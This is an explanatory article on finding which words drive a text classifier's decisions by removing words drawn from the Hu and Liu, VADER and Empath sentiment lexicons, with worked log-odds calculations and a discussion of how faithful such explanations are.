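# Finding which words drive a text classifier's decisions with sentiment lexicons and leave-one-word-out tests

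## What does it mean to say that a word drives a model's decision?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam, or favourable or unfavourable review. Many classifiers are neural networks with millions or billions of internal numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a given review was classified as favourable. One simple way to investigate is a leave-one-word-out test, which involves removing a word from the review, running the classifier again and comparing the two outputs. A sentiment lexicon, a published list of words that people have marked as positive, negative or belonging to a theme, gives the researcher a shortlist of words to test.

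### From a text to a label

Most classifiers learn from a training set, a collection of texts that people have labelled. Many produce a probability for each category (or "class") and return the class with the highest one. With two classes, a probability above 0.5 usually means yes. That cut-off is the decision threshold, and users can move it. A restaurant chain that wants to catch every complaint might send a review to a manager whenever the probability of "positive" falls below 0.8.

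In the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through a film review that calls the writing "second-rate" and the cast "great". Their classifier, a logistic regression, uses six facts about the review, including the number of positive lexicon words (three) and negative ones (two). It multiplies each fact by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a total, z, of 0.833. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns this total into a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive, so the classifier labels it "positive".

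The total of 0.833 is the review's log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the class. Log-odds are zero when the two classes are equally likely and can take any positive or negative value. Evidence adds up on this scale, but not on the probability scale. In the textbook's model, every positive lexicon word adds 2.5 to the log-odds. Removing "great" lowers them to about −1.68, which includes a drop of 0.01 because the review is one word shorter. The probability falls from 0.70 to 0.16 and the label flips. In a review that started at 0.99, the same loss of 2.5 leaves a probability of 0.89. Removing a word with a fixed weight can therefore reduce the probability by 54 percentage points in one review and 10 in another.

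A logistic regression over words gives each word a weight that anyone can look up. A neural network has no such fixed weight for each word, because a word's contribution depends on the words around it. Researchers are therefore interested in testing these models from the outside, by changing the input text and measuring how the output changes.

### Words and tokens

Lexicons list words, but most current language models take tokens as input, which are strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. *Words and Tokens* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes byte-pair encoding, the usual way to build that vocabulary. The algorithm starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair in a large body of text. After tens of thousands of merges, most English words are single tokens, and only rarer ones are split into several.

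A token usually includes the space before the word, and capitalizing a word can change its tokens. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, "anyhow" is one token in the middle of a sentence and two ("Any" and "how") at the start. Text in languages other than English splits into more tokens per word. A 16-word Spanish sentence from a recipe for plantains came to 33 tokens. Anyone who removes a word must therefore remove all its tokens, and should check whether the tokens of neighboring words have changed. For example, deleting "Superb" from the start of "Superb food" leaves "food" without its leading space, which may make it a different token.

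### Language models that return a label

A researcher can also skip the training set and prompt a large language model, which generates text one token at a time. The prompt contains the review and an instruction to answer "positive" or "negative". In *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026) surveyed earlier studies of this kind and found that all of them accepted the returned label without trying to measure confidence. They object that this leaves no threshold to adjust. It also limits word-removal tests, because the researcher sees no change until the label flips. A word whose removal lowers the model's confidence from near certainty to about 50% can look the same as a word with no effect.

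The remedy is to read the probabilities that the model gives to the label tokens, where the provider makes them available. This is easy when each label is one token and no two labels share it. It is harder with labels like "card_arrived" and "card_declined" from a bank's help desk. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) points out that these begin the same way, so the researcher has to run the model several times to tell them apart. Longer labels are also at a disadvantage. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the label "very positive" gets a lower probability than "positive" on a glowing review because its probability is the product of two token probabilities, and a product of two fractions is smaller than either.

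*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) reports that with minimal prompts, the label tokens had probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−31, so the model would almost certainly have written something else. This is easy to miss because researchers often rescale the label probabilities to add up to one, which turns 10^−12 and 3 × 10^−12 into 0.25 and 0.75. If removing a word shifts that ratio, the shift could well be noise. Prompts that gave the labels higher probabilities also classified better, so it is worth checking the raw probabilities before interpreting any word's effect.

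### Three claims about "superb"

The claim that "superb" drives a classifier's decisions on restaurant reviews could mean three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

Saying that a word like "superb" drives a model's decision could mean that it occurs more often in positive reviews than in negative ones. This is a claim about the texts, so anyone can check it by counting, without running a model. Researchers disagree about how much such counts are worth. *Competency Problems* (2021) starts from the strict assumption that no single word should carry information about the label when a task requires understanding language, which makes every simple correlation between word and label spurious. The paper does allow that "amazing" might correlate legitimately with praise in a random sample of real film reviews. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*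 (2020) separates genuine correlations from spurious ones. Among the words with large positive weights in a film-review classifier, "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" seem genuine, while "animated" and "spielberg" do not.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) analysed the strict position with a toy grammar and showed that a word can correlate with a label that would stay the same if the word changed. In restaurant reviews, "valet" might be such a word if expensive places get better ratings. Eisenstein also showed that a label can depend on a word that has no correlation with it. For example, "hardly" could reverse the verdict of a sentence yet appear equally often in good and bad reviews, since it reverses both praise and blame.

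The report could instead mean that "superb" changes this model's output on this review. That is a local claim, and a list of such effects for one text is a local explanation. A local claim that is true of one review may be false of another. Removing "superb" from "The food was superb" leaves a classifier little to go on, but removing any one word from "Superb food, wonderful staff, best night of our year" probably wouldn't change the verdict.

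It could also mean that "superb" changes the model's output across many reviews, which is a global claim. Researchers usually test this by pooling local results, which can hide differences between reviews. If removing the word lowers the score by 30 percentage points in half of the reviews and has no effect in the other half, the average effect is 15 points, which is not the effect in any review. If the sample includes many sentences like "far from superb", where removing the word might raise the score, positive and negative effects can cancel and leave an average near zero for a word that matters nearly everywhere it appears. The result also depends on which reviews are included. A word that appears in a dozen reviews out of 100,000 may be decisive in all twelve and still explain almost nothing about the classifier's overall behaviour.

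A leave-one-word-out test gives direct evidence about the local claim, and about the global claim if it is repeated over a sensible sample. It doesn't measure how often the word occurs in positive reviews.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They think it is dangerous to confuse the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a wrong account of the model's reasoning.

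An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model, so its helpfulness is not a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with it, because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation. Yet the highlights would not show which words the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg also want human judgement kept out of the measurement of faithfulness, because people who could judge it would already understand the model and would not need an explanation.

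They also expect that no method will ever be perfectly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds the criterion of utility, which is whether an explanation helps users achieve their goals, and concludes that no single metric is sufficient across all tasks.

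The method tests only words from a sentiment lexicon, which people already regard as emotive, so its results will look plausible whatever the model is doing. Most readers would accept "superb", "delicious" and "awful" as the words driving the decisions even if the classifier relied mainly on the word "Tuesday". Any evidence about the model therefore has to come from removing words and checking how its output changes.

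### Explaining the model and explaining the world

People who ask which words matter may want to understand the model, or they may want to understand the data and the people who produced it. *Inducing Generalizable and Interpretable Lexica* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls these aims "explaining the model" and "explaining the world", and illustrates the difference with the sentence "The food was pretty and tasty!" The highest attention weight, an internal quantity of some neural networks, might fall on "and". Shapley values, which average a word's effect over all the orders in which the words could be added to the text, might be highest for "food" and the exclamation mark. A hand-made list of positive and negative words would pick out "pretty" and "tasty".

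Geng and colleagues say that computer scientists mostly want to explain models while social scientists mostly want to explain the world, and they side with the social scientists. They found that lexicon scores identified explanatory words more reliably than a strong neural network combined with SHAP, a popular method of estimating Shapley values. But crowd workers were the judges, so the result reflects what people find sensible and isn't evidence that a network uses the lexicon words.

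The opposite mistake, treating an explanation of the model as a fact about the world, is common. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or of LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction. About 42.5% of them treated the explanations as evidence about the data itself, such as which smartphone features customers prefer. Wang and colleagues also ran both methods on simulated data where they knew the true relationships. The explanations were often right on average, but some were badly wrong, even when the model predicted well.

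Correlated features were the main cause among the properties of the data. Another cause was that equally accurate models can rely on different features. Wang and colleagues did not test word removal, but both problems probably affect it too. If "superb" and "delicious" tend to appear in the same reviews, one classifier may depend on the first and another on the second, with the same accuracy. A removal test would correctly identify a different word for each classifier. A restaurant owner who took either result as a finding about diners would be mistaken, because the result depends on which classifier training happened to produce. Wang and colleagues would accept the owner using such results to propose hypotheses, provided the owner then tested them by other means.

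### Why start from a lexicon?

The procedure has three steps:

1. Look up which words of the text appear in the lexicon. These are the candidate set.
2. Remove one candidate, run the model on what is left, put the word back, and go on to the next.
3. Compare each output with the output on the full text.

The method combines established techniques and has no founding paper. Psychologists have long used expert-made word lists, and researchers have been deleting or masking words to measure their importance to neural networks since at least 2016. Steps 2 and 3 don't require a lexicon, and many researchers instead remove every word in turn.

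One reason not to test every word is the number of model runs. Testing every word in a 200-word review takes 201 runs, including one for the full text. If eight of the words are in the lexicon, testing only those takes nine runs. Over 10,000 such reviews, that is 90,000 runs instead of about two million. The saving may hardly matter with a small classifier on one's own machine, but it can determine whether a study is affordable with a large language model billed by the token.

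There is a stronger, statistical reason to test only lexicon words, at least for global claims. If a researcher tests each of 20,000 vocabulary words for an effect at the usual 5% level, about 1,000 will pass by chance even if no word has any effect. *Competency Problems* corrects its own word statistics with the Bonferroni correction, a very conservative remedy that divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 20,000 words would then need a p-value below 0.0000025. With 500 lexicon words the threshold is 0.0001, so a real effect of modest size is more likely to be detected. This only works if the researcher picks the lexicon before looking at the results.

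The remaining attraction of starting from a sentiment lexicon is that people can understand the output. A restaurant manager can make sense of a table of effects for "superb", "bland" and "rude", but not one headed by "the", "and" and a comma, even if the second table is more faithful. But Geng and colleagues note that expert-made lexicons take years to refine and still have limited coverage. A word like "spielberg" doesn't belong on a list of emotive words, so a test that starts from such a list will never try removing it.

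## What is in the Hu and Liu, VADER and Empath word lists?

Hu and Liu's list sorts words into positive and negative, VADER's gives each entry a score, and Empath's groups words into themes such as "violence" and "cleaning". The lists were made to measure opinions and themes in large collections of text. Their use in testing classifiers came later, and some quirks that did little harm in the original use matter more in these tests.

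### Hu and Liu's product reviews

By 2004 a popular camera could have hundreds of online reviews, more than most shoppers would read. Hu and Liu's *Mining and Summarizing Customer Reviews* described a program that summarizes such reviews by counting how many praise or criticize each feature. In their example, 253 reviews of a digital camera praise its picture quality and 6 criticize it. The program needed a way to tell words of praise from words of criticism, and the word list came from that work.

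The program first looked for product features, which it took to be nouns and noun phrases that appear in more than 1% of the review sentences, such as "picture" or "battery life". Every adjective in a sentence that mentioned such a feature counted as an opinion word. To label the adjectives, Hu and Liu wrote a seed list of 30 very common ones, with "great", "fantastic", "nice" and "cool" on the positive side and "bad" and "dull" on the negative side. They then spread the labels through WordNet, a database that links English words to their synonyms and antonyms:

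1. Take an adjective without a label and look up its synonyms. If one of them is on the seed list, give the adjective the same label.
2. Otherwise look up its antonyms. If one of those is on the seed list, give the adjective the opposite label.
3. Add the newly labelled adjective to the seed list and go on to the next. Keep going through the adjectives until a full pass adds nothing new.

WordNet groups "fast" with "swift", "quick" and "rapid", and its antonym "slow" with "sluggish", "tardy" and "leisurely". If "fast" is positive, "swift" becomes positive and "slow" negative, which then makes "sluggish" and "leisurely" negative too. These labels make sense for a camera's shutter but less sense for a Sunday lunch, where "leisurely" can be praise. When a word's synonyms had conflicting labels, the program used the first one it found. It dropped any word it could not connect to a seed.

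Hu and Liu tried the program on reviews of two cameras, a phone, an MP3 player and a DVD player, and read the reviews themselves to decide the right answers. On average, the program correctly identified whether an opinion sentence was positive or negative 84% of the time, ranging from 73% for the DVD player to 95% for one of the cameras. This figure is for the whole program, including a rule that reverses a word's label if "not" or a similar word appears within five words of it. Hu and Liu did not report how many of the individual word labels were right.

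### The list people download today

In their 2004 paper, Hu and Liu acknowledged that their method covered only adjectives, so it missed "I highly recommend the camera", and that it did not measure how strong an opinion was. They kept expanding the list over the following decade, and the released files now include verbs such as "recommend" and nouns such as "masterpiece". The list still doesn't record strength, so "awful" and "slow" are both marked negative, with nothing to show that "awful" is worse.

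*VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) reports that the Hu and Liu list has 2,006 positive and 4,783 negative words, or 6,789 in total. The list is much longer than the 500-word lexicon in the earlier example of correcting for multiple tests. Testing every word would require a Bonferroni threshold of about 0.0000074, only about three times the threshold for a vocabulary of 20,000. Much of the statistical advantage of using a lexicon therefore depends on shortening the list first, for example to the words that occur at least 50 times in the reviews.

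Many entries in the Hu and Liu lists are misspelled. According to a note at the top of the negative file, *Opinion Lexicon* (2012), the misspellings were included deliberately because they are frequent in social media. That file includes both "aweful" and "awful", and seven drawn-out versions of "slow", such as "sloooow". The positive file, *positive-words.txt*, has four wrong spellings of "excellent". These entries are useful for finding candidate words in real reviews, although a tokenizer will probably split them into several tokens.

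According to the same note, a sentence can contain an opinion word without expressing an opinion. For example, the list labels "plot" as negative, which suits a conspiracy, but film reviewers often use the word without meaning any criticism. "Stew" and "squash" are also negative, so a restaurant review can pick up two negative words just by naming dishes. Some related words have opposite labels. "Cheap" is negative while "cheaper" and "cheapest" are positive, and "tender" is positive while "tenderness" is negative. "Tough" is positive, although it is a criticism when applied to a steak. Among political words, "conservative" is negative and "progressive" is positive.

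A wrong label does no harm if the researcher uses the list only to choose candidates, because "tough" becomes a candidate whichever half of the list it is in. The classifier's output then shows whether removing it raises or lowers the score. A neutral word like "stew" adds one extra run per review. Wrong labels do matter if the researcher uses them as predictions, for instance by counting how often removing a "positive" word makes a review look worse. A sensible classifier that treats "tough" as a complaint about steak would then appear to be making a mistake.

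### How VADER got its scores

Hutto and Gilbert designed VADER to handle tweets, where people express feelings through emoticons, slang and abbreviations, and to measure how strong those feelings are. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a proprietary dictionary popular with psychologists, had almost 4,500 words in 76 categories at the time, but it didn't score their strength, so a tool that used it would rate "exceptional" food and "okay" food the same. AFINN, a list by the Danish researcher Finn Årup Nielsen, scores about 2,500 words from −5 to +5.

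For VADER, Hutto and Gilbert started with LIWC and two other established word lists, then added a full list of Western emoticons, initialisms such as "LOL" and slang such as "meh". This gave them more than 9,000 candidates. Ten online workers rated each one on a scale from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), without seeing it in a sentence. To take part, workers had to score at least 80% on a reading test and 90% on a training exercise. Each batch of 25 items included five with known ratings, and Hutto and Gilbert discarded all of a worker's ratings for the batch if three of these five were too far from the known ones.

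Hutto and Gilbert asked the workers to choose the score they thought "most other people" would choose, rather than give their own opinion of a word, because in pilot runs this had brought the ratings closer together without changing the average much. The published spread of ratings therefore probably understates how much people differ in their reactions to a word.

An entry stayed on the VADER list if its mean rating was not zero and the standard deviation of its ratings was below 2.5. Just over 7,500 entries met both conditions. "Great" has a score of 3.1, "good" 1.9 and "okay" 0.9, while "horrible" has −2.5 and the frowning emoticon ":(" has −2.2. According to sentibank, an archive of sentiment dictionaries, about 4,200 entries are negative and 3,300 are positive.

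Both conditions are lenient. If nine raters gave a word 0 and the tenth gave it 1, the mean would be 0.1 and the standard deviation about 0.3, so the word would stay. If five raters gave it +3 and five gave it −1, the standard deviation would be about 2.1 and the word would stay with a score of 1, which none of them chose. Researchers who want a cleaner candidate set can apply a stricter rule, such as keeping only the words that all ten raters put on the same side of zero. According to vaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, the released file lists each entry's mean, standard deviation and raw ratings, although the software only uses the mean.

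### VADER's rules and compound score

VADER is also a program that scores whole texts. It adds up the scores of the words it finds and adjusts them by five rules. Hutto and Gilbert derived the rules from 800 strongly worded tweets, which two experts read closely. To find out how large some of the adjustments should be, they wrote variations of 30 tweets, changing only the punctuation, the capitals or an adverb, and had 30 workers rate the results. The rules are:

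- Exclamation marks make a text more intense in whichever direction it already leans. The first added 0.29 points in the experiment, the second 0.22 and the third 0.21.
- A sentiment word in capitals gains 0.73 points if other words are not in capitals. In NLTK, a Python toolkit that includes VADER, the program checks that some but not all of the words are capitalized, so a customer who writes the entire review in capitals gets no extra points.
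- Intensifiers such as "extremely" add 0.29 points to the strength of a word. "Marginally" weakens it.
- "But" halves the scores of the words before it and increases the scores of the words after it by half.
- A negation among the three words before a sentiment word reverses its score. Hutto and Gilbert found that looking back three words catches nearly 90% of the cases where negation flips the meaning. The software multiplies the score by −0.74, so "not great" is less negative than "great" is positive.

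The adjusted total, x, could be any size, so the software converts it into a compound score between −1 and 1:

compound = x / √(x² + 15)

Hutto and Gilbert count a text as positive if its compound score is above 0.05, negative if it is below −0.05, and neutral in between. "The food was great" has a total of 3.1 and a compound score of 0.62. Adding a second "great" doubles the total to 6.2 but raises the compound score only to 0.85. Removing the only "great" in a text therefore lowers the compound score by 0.62, while removing one of two lowers it by 0.22. Probabilities also change less near the top of their scale.

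VADER's rules can reverse the sign of a sentence's score, as in the VADER paper's example "The food here is great, but the service is horrible". The word scores alone add up to 3.1 − 2.5 = 0.6, which gives a positive compound score of 0.15. With the rule for "but", "great" contributes 1.55 and "horrible" −3.75, which gives a compound score of −0.49.

Suppose VADER is the classifier under test. Removing "great" lowers the score from −0.49 to −0.70, so its word effect is 0.20. Removing "horrible" raises the score to 0.37, so its word effect is −0.87. "Horrible" has more than four times the effect of "great" in this sentence, even though "great" has the larger score in the file.

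A researcher who downloads the word list and uses it only to choose candidates loses these rules. The candidate set will include "great" and "horrible" and not "not", "extremely" or "but", which the program handles by rule and doesn't score. In the example, deleting "but" would move VADER's output from −0.49 to 0.15 and flip the label, though a test limited to the scored words wouldn't include that deletion. The scores are also a poor guide to the effect of removing a word in context. The file gives "great" a score of 3.1 even when "not" comes before it in the text, so anyone comparing the scores with measured word effects should at least set the negated cases aside.

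VADER's published accuracy was also measured with the word list and rules together. On about 4,200 tweets, its scores had a correlation of 0.881 with the average judgement of 20 people, compared with 0.888 for a single person's ratings. For sorting the tweets into positive, neutral and negative, VADER's F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.96, compared with 0.84 for individual raters. Hutto and Gilbert also added the same rules to other lexicons and to machine-learning models, which raised F1 by an average of only 2.1%. That suggests accuracy on a typical tweet depends mostly on the words. The average is less useful for a study of single sentences, because it reveals little about the few tweets where "but" or "not" decides the sentiment.

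### Empath's themes from fiction

*Empath* (Fast, Chen and Bernstein, 2016) has 200 ready-made word categories, 32 of them emotional, and lets users create new ones from a few examples. A researcher can use these categories to check whether a classifier responds to a theme, such as money or dirt, for which a list of positive and negative words is little help.

Each Empath category starts with a name and two to five seed terms. Most of these came from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, such as "a shirt is a kind of clothing". The seeds for the emotion categories came from a hierarchy of emotions in the psychological literature, which defines "lust" by "desire", "passion" and "infatuation".

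The rest of the words came from fiction. Fast and colleagues trained a small neural network on 1.8 billion words of stories from Wattpad, a site for amateur writers. The network learned to predict which words occur near each other, and in doing so it assigned 150 numbers to each word, called its embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings. To fill the category "clothing", Empath adds the embeddings of "clothing", "shirt" and "hat":

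query = v(clothing) + v(shirt) + v(hat)

It then finds the words whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity, A·B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖), measures this and equals 1 when the directions are identical. The search for "clothing" returns words such as "blazer", "vest" and "sweater". The closest words to "depressed" are "sad" at 0.75 and "heartbroken" at 0.74, with "sick" further down at 0.69.

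Fast and colleagues chose amateur fiction because its writers describe feelings and physical scenes explicitly. The drawback is that words can end up close together just because they appear in the same scenes. Fast and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that characters often pull guns out of gloveboxes, though "gun" and "glovebox" don't belong in the same category.

Three paid workers therefore judged how strongly each word related to its category, and a word stayed in Empath if at least two of them thought it was at least weakly related. The workers accepted 96% of the words. They removed "yoga" from fashion and "crate" from furniture, but kept "jukebox" under dance. Checking all 200 categories, with more than 10,000 words, cost $840.

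### What the 0.906 correlation means

The main evidence for Empath is its average correlation of 0.906 with LIWC across 12 themes that both tools cover, including anger, money, death and work. Fast and colleagues counted each tool's words for these themes in a mixture of tweets, film and hotel reviews, online opinions and chapters from classic novels. A high correlation means that documents with many of LIWC's "death" words also tend to have many of Empath's. The correlations range from 0.82 for work to 0.95 for positive emotion. Two older, established lexicons had average correlations with LIWC of 0.876 and 0.899 on the categories they share with it, so by this measure Empath matches LIWC about as closely as they do.

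Some of the agreement comes from tuning. Fast and colleagues chose seed words to match LIWC's categories as closely as possible, using a separate set of 900 documents. They also accepted "weakly related" words because that gave the best agreement with LIWC. When they dropped "kill" from the seeds for death, the category lost words such as "war" and "murder", and its correlation with LIWC fell to 0.82.

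The correlation is no evidence for categories that LIWC lacks, and Fast and colleagues say they did not test how well those perform. It is also weak evidence about individual words, because common words dominate the counts. A list could contain dozens of irrelevant rare words and still have a high correlation. For example, removing the words that the workers rejected raised the average correlation only from 0.900 to 0.906, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agreement fell in some categories, partly because the workers had removed a few common words that LIWC includes, such as "semester" in the work category.

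For a leave-one-word-out test, Empath is most useful when the researcher has a theme in mind. In genuine and fake hotel reviews, Fast and colleagues found that words about smell were more typical of the fakes (an odds ratio of 1.4) and words about vehicles were more typical of the genuine ones (1.7). A researcher testing a fake-review classifier could use the "smell" category as the candidate set to check whether the classifier uses those words. For restaurant reviews, the researcher could create a new category from the seed words "waiter" and "service".

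### Where the lists agree and disagree

The three lists differ in almost every respect that affects a candidate set:

| | Hu and Liu | VADER | Empath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 6,789 words | Just over 7,500 entries | More than 10,000 words in 200 categories |
| Unit | Words, including misspellings | Words, slang, initialisms and emoticons | Words, some in several categories |
| Label | Positive or negative | Mean rating from −4 to +4 | Theme or emotion |
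| Source | Electronics reviews and WordNet, with later additions | Older lexicons and internet language | Amateur fiction |
| Intended use | Summarizing product reviews | Scoring tweets and similar short texts | Measuring themes in large collections of text |

Looking up single words shows what this means in practice. The first three words in the next table are from VADER's published examples and the last three from Empath's:

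| Word | In Hu and Liu's list | In the other list |
|---|---|---|
| great | Positive | VADER: 3.1 |
| okay | Absent | VADER: 0.9 |
| sux | Absent | VADER: −1.5 |
| underdog | Negative | Empath: heroic |
| chore | Negative | Empath: domestic work |
| virus | Negative | Empath: technology |

The lists agree on "great". "Sux" is missing from Hu and Liu's list, which does have "sucks". For the last three words, a researcher could draw different conclusions from the theme than from the sentiment label. Someone who chose "underdog" because it is labelled negative might expect a film's score to rise when the word is removed, while someone who found it under "heroic" might expect the score to fall. Empath lists "virus" as a technology word, alongside "computer" and "email", which would be a poor reason to test it in a review that mentions a stomach virus.

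Differences in coverage also affect how whole texts are scored. Hutto and Gilbert scored the same tweets with several lexicons, applying VADER's rules to each so that only the words differed. With the lists from LIWC and from Hu and Liu, among others, many tweets that people had rated as positive or negative were scored as neutral. Hutto and Gilbert think this happened because these lists lack emoticons, slang and abbreviations. If a lexicon finds no sentiment words in a tweet, it also provides no candidate words for a removal test.

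The choice of lexicon may hardly matter for other purposes. Fast and colleagues used five emotional categories to classify film reviews, once with Empath's words and once with LIWC's, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Small differences between word lists tend to average out when a program adds up counts over a whole document. Those differences remain in a removal test, because it gives a separate result for each word on the list and no result for words that aren't on it.

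The lexicons are not independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence. LIWC was one of the starting points for VADER's candidate words and the benchmark for tuning Empath, so a word's presence in LIWC, VADER and Empath may partly reflect LIWC's influence. Hu and Liu's list has a more separate origin, so a word on both their list and VADER's has somewhat better support.

Khoo and JohnKhan (2018) compared six lexicons in *Lexicon based sentiment analysis*. They recommend Hu and Liu's list for product reviews and their own list, WKWSCI, for other texts, based on how well each lexicon classifies texts by itself. Someone choosing candidate words for a removal test mainly needs to know which words in the reviews each list contains, and can find out by running the lists over a sample of the reviews and reading the matches. In restaurant reviews, Hu and Liu's list would find "delicious"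 but not "tasty", which isn't on the list.

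## How is a leave-one-word-out test run?

The researcher needs a trained classifier, a collection of texts and a lexicon. The classifier stays the same throughout, and only the texts change. The full procedure is:

1. Choose the lexicon, the class to follow (for example "negative") and a way of removing words, before seeing any results.
2. Look up every word of a text in the lexicon. The words that match are the candidate set.
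3. Run the model on the full text and record the score of the chosen class.
4. Copy the text, remove one candidate from the copy and run the model on it.
5. Subtract this score from the full-text score. The difference is the word effect.
6. Go back to the full text and repeat steps 4 and 5 for the next candidate.
7. Do the same for the other texts, then pool the effects of each word.

Step 6 is easy to get wrong in code. If a program removes "superb" and then removes "awful" without putting "superb" back, it measures the effect of "awful" in a review without "superb", which may be quite different from its effect in the full review. The simplest way to remove a word is to delete it. Some researchers replace it with a mask symbol or another word instead, which can change the results.

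### Matching words to the lexicon

A program should ignore capitals when it looks up a word but keep them in the text it sends to the model, because "Superb" and "superb" can be different tokens. It should also look for emoticons before it strips punctuation, or it will miss ":(" and most other emoticons in VADER's list.

Inflected forms cause more trouble. Reducing each word to its base form can change its sentiment. For example, it would turn "cheaper", which is positive in Hu and Liu's list, into "cheap", which is negative. Searching for the beginnings of words is also risky. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models represent emotion and style, first searched for emotion words with beginnings such as "bor" and "excit". The search silently missed standard forms of those words, so the researchers switched to lists of full forms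 and tested the program on all of them. Such searches can also match too much, as when a search for words starting with "cheer" finds "cheerless". Hu and Liu's list already includes many inflected forms, so exact matching is a sensible default. The researcher can then read through the most common unmatched words to see what is missing.

If a review calls the service "slow" twice, deleting one "slow" leaves the other in place, and the score may hardly move. Deleting both shows whether the word matters, while deleting them one at a time shows which complaint matters. The results can differ a lot, as they did for "great" in VADER, so a table should be labeled with the version used.

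### The word effect in probability and log-odds

Let p be the probability of the chosen class on the full text, and q its probability after the removal of one word. The word effect has two common forms:

probability effect = p − q

log-odds effect = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))

In both, a positive effect means the word raised the model's confidence in the class, and a negative effect means the word lowered it.

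The same change in probability can produce different changes in log-odds. In an example from *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), a loan applicant's estimated risk of default rises from 10% to 20% when the lender takes account of the applicant's revolving credit. This is a log-odds effect of 0.81. A rise from 50% to 60% is also 10 percentage points, but its log-odds effect is 0.41.

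Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed the log-odds form in 2008, before it was used on neural networks, and called it "weight of evidence", according to *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016). They used base-2 logarithms, so an effect of 1 means that the feature doubled the odds. (With natural logarithms, doubling the odds is an effect of 0.69.) They averaged the model's output over the values the feature could have had, rather than deleting the feature. For a pixel in a photograph, this means trying other colours. The credit example similarly compares the applicant with others whose records are otherwise the same, rather than with an applicant who left a blank on the form. Deleting "awful" from "the service was awful" is more like leaving a blank. A leave-one-word-out test therefore uses the arithmetic of weight of evidence, but it measures the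 effect of deleting a word rather than comparing it with words the customer might have written instead.

Rounding can make the model return a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which makes the log-odds infinite. The researcher can avoid this by using the raw scores that many classifiers compute before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, the log-odds are the difference between the two raw scores. For a language model, the researcher can subtract the log-probability of the token "positive" from that of "negative".

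To pool the results for a word, the researcher takes all the texts that contain it and calculates two more numbers:

corpus average = sum of the word's effects / number of texts that contain it

flip rate = number of texts where removing the word changes the label / number of texts that contain it

When averaging a word's effect across a corpus, the researcher should track the score of the same class in every text. If the researcher instead tracks whichever class the model predicted, removing "awful" lowers the score in a review classified as negative, which gives a positive effect, but raises it in a review classified as positive, which gives a negative effect. These effects partly cancel in the average, even though "awful" pushed the prediction toward negative in both reviews.

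### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier gives the review "The food was superb but the service was awful and slow" a 0.85 probability of being negative. Hu and Liu's list contains "superb", "awful" and "slow", so the researcher tests these words, along with "but", which is not on the list.

| Word removed | Probability of "negative" | Probability effect | Log-odds | Log-odds effect |
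|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | | 1.73 | |
| awful | 0.55 | +0.30 | 0.20 | +1.53 |
| superb | 0.95 | −0.10 | 2.94 | −1.21 |
| slow | 0.80 | +0.05 | 1.39 | +0.35 |
| but | 0.70 | +0.15 | 0.85 | +0.89 |

For "awful", the calculation is ln(0.85/0.15) − ln(0.55/0.45) = 1.73 − 0.20 = 1.53. This means the model's odds that the review is negative are 4.6 times as high with "awful" as without it. The effect of "superb" is below zero because removing the word raises the predicted probability that the review is negative.

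"Awful" has the largest effect on both scales, but the order of the next two words depends on the scale. "But" moves the probability by 15 points and "superb" by only 10. On the log-odds scale, "superb" has the larger effect, because going from 0.85 to 0.95 takes more evidence than going from 0.85 to 0.70. Anyone who publishes a ranking of words should therefore say which scale it uses, and ideally show both.

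None of these removals flips the label, since the probability of "negative" stays above 0.5 in every row. A researcher who could see only the labels would find no effect for any of the four words. If the restaurant used a threshold of 0.6 instead, removing "awful" would flip the label. Removing "awful" and "slow" together might flip it even at 0.5, but researchers can't find that out by removing one word at a time.

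Suppose "awful" appears in two other reviews, with log-odds effects of 0.40 and 2.10, and removing it flips the label only in the review with the 2.10 effect. Its average effect across the corpus is then (1.53 + 0.40 + 2.10)/3 = 1.34, and its flip rate is one in three.

### Where the test comes from

The usual reference for this kind of test on text is Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016). They erased parts of what a neural network works with, including single words, and measured how the network's confidence in the correct answer changed. For sentiment, they used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains sentences and phrases from film reviews that people labelled on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

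Their formula for the importance of a word is:

importance = average of [S(full text) − S(text without the word)] / S(full text)

Here S is −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. S is zero when P is 1 and grows as P falls. The average is over all test examples that contain the word.

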